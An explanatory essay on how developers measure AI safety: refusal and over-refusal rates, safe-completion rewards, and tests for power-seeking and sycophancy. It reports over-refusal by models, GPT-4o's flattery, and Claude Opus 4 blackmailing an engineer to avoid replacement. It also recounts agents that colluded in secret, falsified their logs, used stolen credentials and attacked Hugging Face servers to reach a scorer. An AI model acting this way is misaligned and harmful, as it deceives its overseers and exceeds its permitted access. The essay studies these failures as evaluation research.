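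So a list written outside a company can cover more of what the company does, but governments have interests too. Chinese rules also push companies to prevent content that subverts state power or undermines national unity, which AIR 2024 describes as censorship. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the technical document behind the Chinese standard also includes risks that are widely recognised abroad, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement.

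Much of the Chinese list also began as content moderation. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the prohibitions in an early draft of the standard generally matched China's existing rules for online content. The standard does little more than DeepMind's survey to address harms to the people who label data. Its section on managing them covers their training, assessment and division of roles, but not their pay or their exposure to disturbing material. Officials wrote the standard together with AI developers. Its preface names about forty drafting organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, but does not record which of them proposed what.

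## What does a refusal rate measure?

The refusal rate, the simplest score in safety testing, is the share of test prompts that a model declines to answer. A higher rate looks better on a set of harmful prompts. The rate on harmless prompts is called the over-refusal rate, and lower is better.

Refusal rate = harmful prompts refused ÷ harmful prompts asked

Over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ harmless prompts asked

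Suppose two invented models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 90 (90%) | 95 (95%) |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10 (10%) | 55 (55%) |

Model B has the better refusal rate, but it is no better than model A at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anyone could get exactly B's figures by tossing a coin whenever A was about to answer, and refusing on heads. That would stop half of A's 10 harmful answers and half of its 90 harmless ones.

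In real use, most requests are harmless. If one in 100 were harmful, B would refuse 5 more harmful requests than A out of every 10,000 requests, and 4,455 more harmless ones. That might be worth it if the 5 were about making a pandemic virus, but hardly if they were about insulting limericks. A developer that published only the refusal rate on harmful requests would hide the 4,455 extra refusals of harmless ones from readers.

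### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Both formulas require a way to tell a refusal from an answer. The simplest method is a keyword search for phrases such as "I cannot". Another is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort responses into types. A third is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging the responses.

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) graded the same answers by hand, by keyword and with GPT-4 as the judge. Two people graded each answer by hand, and they agreed on at least 93.8% of each model's answers. The table gives the share of 200 harmful prompts that each model refused, counting partial refusals where the method could detect them. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation.

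| Model | By hand | Keywords | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 100% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 100% | 95.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 96% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 96.5% | 67% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 36% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

Keyword matching misses refusals in unexpected wording, so someone has to adapt the list to each model. It also wrongly counts some answers as refusals. When a user asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 first wrote that it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and the program counted the answer as a refusal.

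GPT-4, used as the judge, often missed partial refusals, in which a model declines and then helps anyway. It also declined to grade 11 of the Mistral model's worst answers, on subjects including murder and genocide, because of its own safety training. The researchers counted those 11 as compliance.

Both automatic methods preserve the ranking of the models on the harmless prompts, but not on the harmful ones, as Röttger and colleagues' general claim would imply. With GPT-4 as judge, the top rank on the harmful prompts changed to GPT-4, ahead of two versions of Llama 2 that had refused every harmful prompt according to the human graders. GPT-4 led the better Llama version by only three points.

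A classifier can only apply the distinctions its makers trained it to make. Llama Guard, for instance, would label both a polite refusal and a helpful, harmless reply as safe, so its labels can't be used to count refusals. On its safety evaluations web page, OpenAI describes an automatic grader that separately checks whether an output is unsafe under OpenAI's own policy and whether the model complied with a benign request. A model can pass the first check without refusing anything.

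### An academic test for refusing too much

The researchers collected these answers for XSTest, a test suite from academics at Bocconi University, Oxford and Stanford. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, all of which resemble harmful ones. Some use words with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game, or about a historical event. The 200 harmful prompts change the harmless ones as little as possible, so that killing a Python process (a running program) becomes killing a person. Using both sets identifies models that refuse too much, like Model B, as well as models that answer everything.

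Llama 2 with Meta's original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%, and the model still did not fully comply with any harmful prompt. On this test, the system prompt about doubled over-refusal while adding almost no safety. Röttger and colleagues think that the models were reacting to words such as "kill" and ignoring the rest of the sentence. They could not check this against the training data because Meta had not described it publicly.

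Meta dropped the system prompt after an early version of these findings and other criticism. Soon after Mistral, a French developer, saw its model's answers to the harmful prompts, it added a note that the model was deliberately unmoderated and offered a safety system prompt. An outside test had some influence on what the two developers released, although neither had to respond.

The researchers acknowledge that failing a group of XSTest prompts reveals a specific weakness but passing does not establish a general strength, and that every prompt is a single short question in English. Others might dispute some of their choices. They count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate, so the chatbot that told a parent to give twice the safe dose of paracetamol would have passed. They also write that over-refusal "does not obviously cause harm itself", which is harder to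 accept when the person refused is the parent of a feverish child.

### From refusal to safe completion

In August 2025, OpenAI proposed to stop treating refusal as the main goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts from a failure in o3, an older OpenAI model. o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. OpenAI had trained it to judge the user's apparent intent, which rewording can disguise.

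Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead. The model should be as helpful as the safety policy allows, for instance by giving a general explanation and leaving out the operational details. During reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

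r = h × s

For example, suppose a user asks how car thieves work (the scores here are invented). A detailed guide to stealing a particular car might be very helpful (h = 1) but clearly against the policy (s = 0), so its reward would be 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, would get 0.6. The previous method based the reward on whether the model refused correctly.

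OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The test used to be whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The model must still refuse if a user states a clear intention to do harm, even when the information itself would be permissible.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and collected four answers to each from every model. A reasoning model then marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. In one comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained on safe completion did better on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous purposes, and about as well on openly malicious ones. This is good evidence that the training made a difference to safety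 as OpenAI defines it. The helpfulness results are harder to interpret because they cover only the answers marked safe. If one model gives unsafe answers to the hardest prompts, those prompts drop out of its average but may stay in the other's.

The new measure also gives more power to whoever writes the policy. People who disagree about whether an answer is a refusal can usually settle it by reading the answer. Deciding whether an answer materially lowers a barrier takes expertise and a view of how much help is too much. Here OpenAI supplied the policy, the prompts and the grading instructions, and it had already used the two qualities being graded, safety and helpfulness, as the training reward.

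The boundary between the two approaches is also less clear than their names suggest. In the paper's example, GPT-5 responds to the pyrotechnics question by apologising and saying it can't help with detailed instructions. It then points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. A keyword search would count this as a refusal. XSTest's human graders probably would too if they thought the question harmless, since they treated an answer that only offers alternatives as a full refusal. *ALTSTEER*, a research paper from August 2026, uses the term "safe completions" for something close to this. It describes a method that keeps the model's decision to refuse and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

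OpenAI has recently reported the old measures alongside the new one. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September 2026, claims a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in safely completing unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals, meaning that Astra improved on at least one of the two without getting worse on the other. This is the comparison needed to rule out a Model B. For cyber misuse, OpenAI also gives a plain refusal rate. On tests that use jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

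The cyber figure covers only the model. The company also runs separate classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards, so a request that the model fails to refuse may still be blocked. A high score has limits too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a correction to its account of Astra's alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Those tests concern the model's own behaviour rather than its refusals.

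### Correcting for what people ask

Even a perfectly graded refusal rate gives a rare request the same weight as a common one. Yu and colleagues raise this in their review of 210 safety benchmarks, most of which rely on pass-or-fail results. Their first correction multiplies a model's failure rate by how common that kind of request is:

Frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from tests based on the AIR 2024 risk categories, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. The main text of the paper's latest version mistakenly swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, and the results printed for those two categories do not follow from the formula. The appendix has the rates the other way round, and its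 results do follow. The table shows recalculated results for both categories.

| Category | Prevalence | Refusal rate in main text | Recalculated frequency | Refusal rate in appendix | Recalculated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 0.00007 | 0.951 | 0.00007 |
| Violence | 0.0079 | 0.806 | 0.00153 | 0.848 | 0.00120 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.848 | 0.00901 | 0.806 | 0.01150 |

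With the appendix's figures, 10,000 user requests would produce about 115 failures involving sexual content, 12 involving violence and fewer than one involving hate. The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only four percentage points apart, but the expected number of failures differs almost tenfold. With the main text's figures, the difference would be about sixfold, so it remains large despite the mistake.

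Yu and colleagues also write that the correction preserves the ranking of the models. That is true within one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking can change across categories. Adding up the appendix's frequencies for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm moves Meta's small Llama 3 model, out of 20 models, from seventh on overall refusal rate to third, and Claude 3 Opus from second to fifth. Sexual content dominates the total, and Opus refused less of it.

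The formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, so a model that gave safe, general answers to risky questions would look worse than one that refused them all. Better data would not fix this. The formula also assumes that models respond to real requests as they do to test prompts. Benchmark authors write prompts that a model should refuse, but much of the sexual content in real conversations may be fiction that some developers allow. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and aim only to show that prevalence can change the results. Developers have far larger records of what people ask.

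Frequency still does not measure severity. By the same calculation, Haiku's self-harm failures would occur about once in 90,000 requests, but one of them could lead to a death. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for the size of the loss and test it on copyright, where courts have assigned dollar values to the harm. They start with GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6% on copyright-related jailbreaks, then adjust for the share of requests that are jailbreaks (1%) and the share of alleged infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%). For a platform with about 3.65 million requests a year and a typical award of $31,591, the expected liability is roughly $10,000 a year, which they offer only as an order of magnitude. Most harms in a safety taxonomy have no such record of court awards, so somebody would have to choose a dollar value for them.

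In their latest demonstration, Yu and colleagues stop counting refusals and instead grade chatbots' replies to American teenagers in distress on qualities such as empathy and responsiveness. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard 12.5% of the time. Yet Yu and colleagues estimate the potential burden of harm from Sol at about 14 times that from Sonnet, because they assume that ChatGPT has a 59% share of use and Claude 3%. By their figures, Sol has about 20 times as many of these conversations, so its estimated burden per conversation is lower. A regulator could use the total to decide which company to inspect first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

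### Cheap and controllable, or simply useful?

Refusal rates may be popular because they take little work to collect and are easy for a developer to change. In XSTest, adding a safety system prompt, with no retraining, raised the Mistral model's refusals of harmful prompts from 36% to 96.5%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 1.6% to 18.8%. Careful grading takes a lot of work. Reading each XSTest answer from five model set-ups twice meant 4,500 readings. OpenAI's test of safe completion produced about 36,000 answers per model, which makes an automatic grader hard to avoid.

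Those who favour refusal rates say that they allow comparison between models, that other people can repeat the test, and that they bear directly on misuse. Comparison is sound as long as everyone uses the same prompts and the same grader. The same Mistral model could score 7.5% or 36% if one company graded its responses by keyword and another used human readers. Repeating a test can also give different results. Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in wording could turn a refusal into an answer, and that GPT-4 responded slightly differently to identical prompts at different times, even on settings meant to remove randomness.

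The best of these arguments is that refusal is connected with misuse. When somebody openly asks for help with an attack, a refusal withholds that help, and OpenAI kept refusal for this case. The connection is weaker when the user hides the purpose or spreads the request over several messages, and 143 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review test only single exchanges. Refusal has no connection with harms that nobody asks for, such as a wrong dose.

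Commercial interest can't fully explain the use of refusal rates, because academics with no model to sell adopted them too. XSTest, which exposed the problem of over-refusal, is also scored by counting refusals, and Yu and colleagues based their first correction on refusal rates. Low cost appeals to a university department at least as much as to a large company. OpenAI, which could afford something more elaborate, built the replacement and wrote the policy that defines what counts as safe under it.

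## Why did developers choose to test for power-seeking and sycophancy?

Refusal rates and usage policies concern what people ask a model to do. Developers also test the model's own dispositions, and tests for two of them, power-seeking and sycophancy, have become standard. Power-seeking is a tendency to acquire or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what a task requires. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Theorists raised the concern about power-seeking years before anyone had a chatbot to test.

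### From a harmless goal to a bid for power

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. A program that has to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees, for example, can't do so once somebody switches it off, so staying on serves its goal. Getting a second power supply and stopping anyone from changing the target to 15 degrees would also help. Omohundro expected almost all sufficiently advanced systems to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

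The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same instrumental ones.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out a six-step argument about this risk. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. The argument concerns systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated how likely each step was to come true by 2070 if the earlier steps did.

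| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
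| This loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives the probability of the whole sequence:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith called his overall estimate of about 5% highly unstable, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. His argument is a threat model whose third and fourth steps depend on whether models seek power in ways nobody intended, so a developer who takes it seriously has a reason to test for early signs of this behavior.

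Critics doubt that the theory supports such a grave conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would be useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it whatever the consequences. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

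Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, relies on counting. In a simple example, an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes have different values, then in three-quarters of the possible ways to assign those values, the agent can reach the best outcome only by staying on. In this sense, most sets of values favour avoiding shutdown.

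Thorstad replies that nobody shuffles the values of a trained system. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't plausible that he could easily have had the reverse values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. This is a good objection to predicting a system's behaviour by counting possible values, but experiments are still needed to show what training does to real models.

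### Asking a model what it would do

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Writing test questions by hand is slow and expensive, so they had language models write them. For a typical test of a disposition, the method worked as follows:

1. The researchers described a behaviour, such as wanting to acquire resources, and sometimes wrote a few sample questions.
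2. A language model wrote many more questions and marked the answer that a model with this behaviour would give.
3. The researchers used a model to filter out questions that fitted the behaviour poorly or had the wrong answer marked.
4. Paid workers checked a sample of the questions. They agreed with 90% to 100% of the marked answers.
5. The model under test answered the questions that were left.

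Here is an invented question of the same form:

> You schedule a hospital's operating theatres. An administrator offers you control of the hospital's whole budget, which you do not need for scheduling. Do you accept?
>
> (A) Yes, because the extra control could be useful later.
>
> (B) No, because the task does not require it.

Answer A counts as power-seeking. The score is simple:

Power-seeking score = answers that match the behaviour ÷ questions asked

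A model that gives the power-seeking answer to 70 of 100 questions scores 70%. If that answer is A for half the questions and B for the other half, a model that guesses will score about 50%. In the sycophancy tests, a user briefly describes themselves, for instance by stating their politics, and then asks a question. The score is the share of answers that match what such a user would probably want to hear.

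Perez and colleagues produced 154 datasets in this way. Their results describe models that developers replaced long ago. Larger models repeated the user's views more often than smaller ones, and more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and keep their goals. The researchers also looked at training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. More of this training made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. But large models were sycophantic even without it, so this training could not be the only cause of sycophancy.

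A multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak. It pointed out that language models might express a desire for power only because their training data contains similar text. For example, a model trained on a lot of science fiction may choose the power-seeking answer for that reason alone.

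Reassuring answers have the same weakness. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand enough about human values not to follow a badly worded goal to terrible ends. The answer does show that GPT-4o could recognise the right response when asked directly.

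By 2025, developers were also testing these dispositions in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes a series of actions. For the system card of Claude Opus 4, released that May, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails also stated that the replacement shared the model's values and was more capable, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

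Later that year, Anthropic reported lower rates of sycophancy and power-seeking for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company relied partly on automated audits, in which one model stages a scenario and another grades how the tested model behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI also ran some of their disposition tests on each other's models. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra also includes alignment tests.

Agentic tests come closer to real behaviour, but a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

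### Two reasons to worry about flattery

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worried about sycophancy because of the way developers train models. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, explained the problem in a 2021 essay with a story about an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates would do whatever won the child's approval, and the child would struggle to tell them from the honest ones. People who train a system more capable than themselves are in a similar position, because they can reward only what looks good to them.

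Much simpler systems have already exploited a gap of this kind. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which hid the dry tomatoes from it, and stopped watering them. On this view, a chatbot that praises a bad poem is an early, mild case of behavior that would be dangerous in a system able to mislead experts.

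The other reason is that flattery already harms people who use chatbots. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

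OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

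To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on users' ratings.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Neither answer has changed, but training would now favour flattery.

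No release test covered sycophancy. OpenAI had tested the update with questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but had used them more to track progress than to stop a release. A small number of users had tried the model and seemed to like it, but that trial could hardly have caught the problem because people tend to like being flattered.

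Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and Perez and colleagues had published their tests more than two years earlier. By OpenAI's own account, alignment theory had not been enough, and it added a sycophancy test to its release process only after a public failure. The episode also gives some support to the defenders' point that developers learn from deployment, since OpenAI recognised the problem within days by watching early use and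 feedback.

The behaviour in April was also broader than what the 2022 tests measured, which was whether a model repeats an opinion the user has revealed. Someone who asks whether to quit a job in a rage may have stated no opinion for the model to repeat. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues, a largely academic group, proposed a broader concept, which they call social sycophancy, in *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for measuring it. They define it as excessive protection of a person's "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept.

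One study compared 11 models with human respondents on requests for advice and on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than the humans did, even when the user was clearly in the wrong. When given each side of a moral conflict in turn, the models told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of cases.

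This definition comes closer to describing what went wrong in April, but choosing human replies as the baseline assumes they are about as blunt as they should be. Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a good friend or therapist would be. Cheng and colleagues also found that datasets of human preferences, like those developers use in training, reward social sycophancy. This evidence about everyday advice supports the alignment researchers' original worry.

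### A small community and its funders

Some scholars think the choice of dispositions reflects the concerns of a particular community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the founding ideas of AI safety to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future), and the study of human extinction and similar risks. Shazeda Ahmed discussed research that she and several colleagues did on the culture of AI safety in a talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy.

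The study describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, its own research papers and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, joins a technology company to build language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. Money also helped the community grow. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects before the exchange went bankrupt. The study argues that the community is sure to keep influencing the debate about AI, now that its members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations.

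The history of these tests fits that description. Carlsmith wrote his threat model while working at a funder. Thorstad lists OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, among the organisations that have devoted significant resources to existential risk from AI. Cotra, who helped explain why sycophancy mattered, later joined METR and investigated OpenAI's agents there. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk lost some of academia's strengths when they built their own intellectual world outside it.

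Such a community could also change what people mean by safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a simple definition of the field, as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. The *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed its scope. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues say the 2026 edition is meant to complement broader assessments by others. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, though, so companies were not alone in accepting the narrower focus.

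This is good evidence that the community has influence, but only circumstantial evidence about who chose the tests inside a company. The community's members also disagree with one another. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but he found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. A test can also be worth having whatever the reasons for creating it. GPT-4o encouraged some people to act on impulse, and they needed a sycophancy test whether or not they were concerned about extinction.

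The main reply to the critics is that the theorists anticipated failures that later happened. The GPT-4o episode supports this for sycophancy. For power-seeking, the most informative case so far took place in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

That month, OpenAI ran a benchmark of hacking ability called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did next.

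OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

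The agents looked for ways to deceive a scorer that did not exist. Some learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Others searched Hugging Face for information about the scorer. One agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and later found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files by uploading a malicious dataset. Another ran its own code on the servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

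METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand the scorer, based partly on an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
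| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them. These figures are rough because AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting and METR had no time to check it in detail. Sol was also one of the models OpenAI had been running on ExploitGym.

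Omohundro and Bostrom expected a machine to gather resources because resources are useful, without needing to assume that it would love power for its own sake. These agents lend that prediction some support, since two-thirds of them showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials that could serve many purposes. The intrusion also comes close to Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* quotes, as active efforts to gain and keep power in ways that designers didn't intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives.

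Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Some of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing and had little to lose, but one gave up a very large remaining budget for the group. An agent with a strong drive to preserve itself would probably not do that. A test that looked only for agents hoarding resources for themselves would have missed much of the cooperation that made the attack possible.

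The agents' reasoning also weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's good answers. Many of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did, though one agent refused to take part, another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried.

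A questionnaire about the desire for power would be a poor predictor of any of this, since the agents could say what was wrong with the attack and still join it. There is a stronger case for testing whether agents use credentials nobody gave them, leave the systems they are supposed to work in, falsify records, or report wrongdoing by other agents. Developers can test for these without settling whether models have a general drive for power.

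METR's investigation could not settle that either. Its agreed scope left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their behaviour arose in training. The behaviour that the theorists had warned about turned up when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

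## Do developers measure mainly what they can train against?

Once a developer has a test for a behaviour such as using stolen credentials, it can train its next model to pass that test. Critics suspect that companies therefore measure the harms they know how to train away and neglect the others.

### From a test to a training signal

To reduce sycophancy, for example, researchers collect prompts that tend to elicit flattery and build an automatic grader to score each answer. The scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training. Developers can also have the model write many answers, discard those the grader fails, and train the model on the rest. Either way, the model produces more of the answers that the grader scores highly, and its score improves.

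AI agents can now run much of this loop. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce a given safety failure with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report a larger experiment, run partly at Anthropic. They chose ten widely studied failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, power-seeking, deception and privacy violations, and assigned three to five benchmarks to each. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on one failure at a time:

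1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote the code.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions.
4. The agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent used the result to choose its next method.

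A run lasted up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closed 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 0.6 but the geometric mean would be 0. An agent therefore couldn't get a good overall score by mastering two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

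### Goodhart's law

The researchers needed that precaution because of Goodhart's law, which *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is the grader's verdict. Training strengthens whatever earns a good verdict, which may be honesty or a habit that happens to satisfy the grader.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that every prompt in a sycophancy test begins with the user's political views. The model tailors its answers to those views 60% of the time before training and 10% afterwards. In a new test, the user states no views but objects to a correct answer, and the model gives in 60% of the time before training and 50% afterwards. The model has mostly learned to ignore political introductions, which can happen without anyone cheating. A real fix would have lowered both rates by similar amounts.

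If the critics are right, harms with automatic graders should be over-represented in testing, scores should rise more on familiar tests than on new tests of the same harm, and harms without graders should drop out of testing.

### Which harms have graders?

All ten of Chen and colleagues' failures have automatic graders, but their loop requires such graders, so the list can't show how many harms lack them. To find out whether gradable harms are over-represented, someone would have to take a list of harms drawn up for another purpose, mark which ones a program can grade, and compare how often developers test for those and for the rest. The heavy use of pass-or-fail scoring, described earlier, fits the prediction, but it is common in academic benchmarks too.

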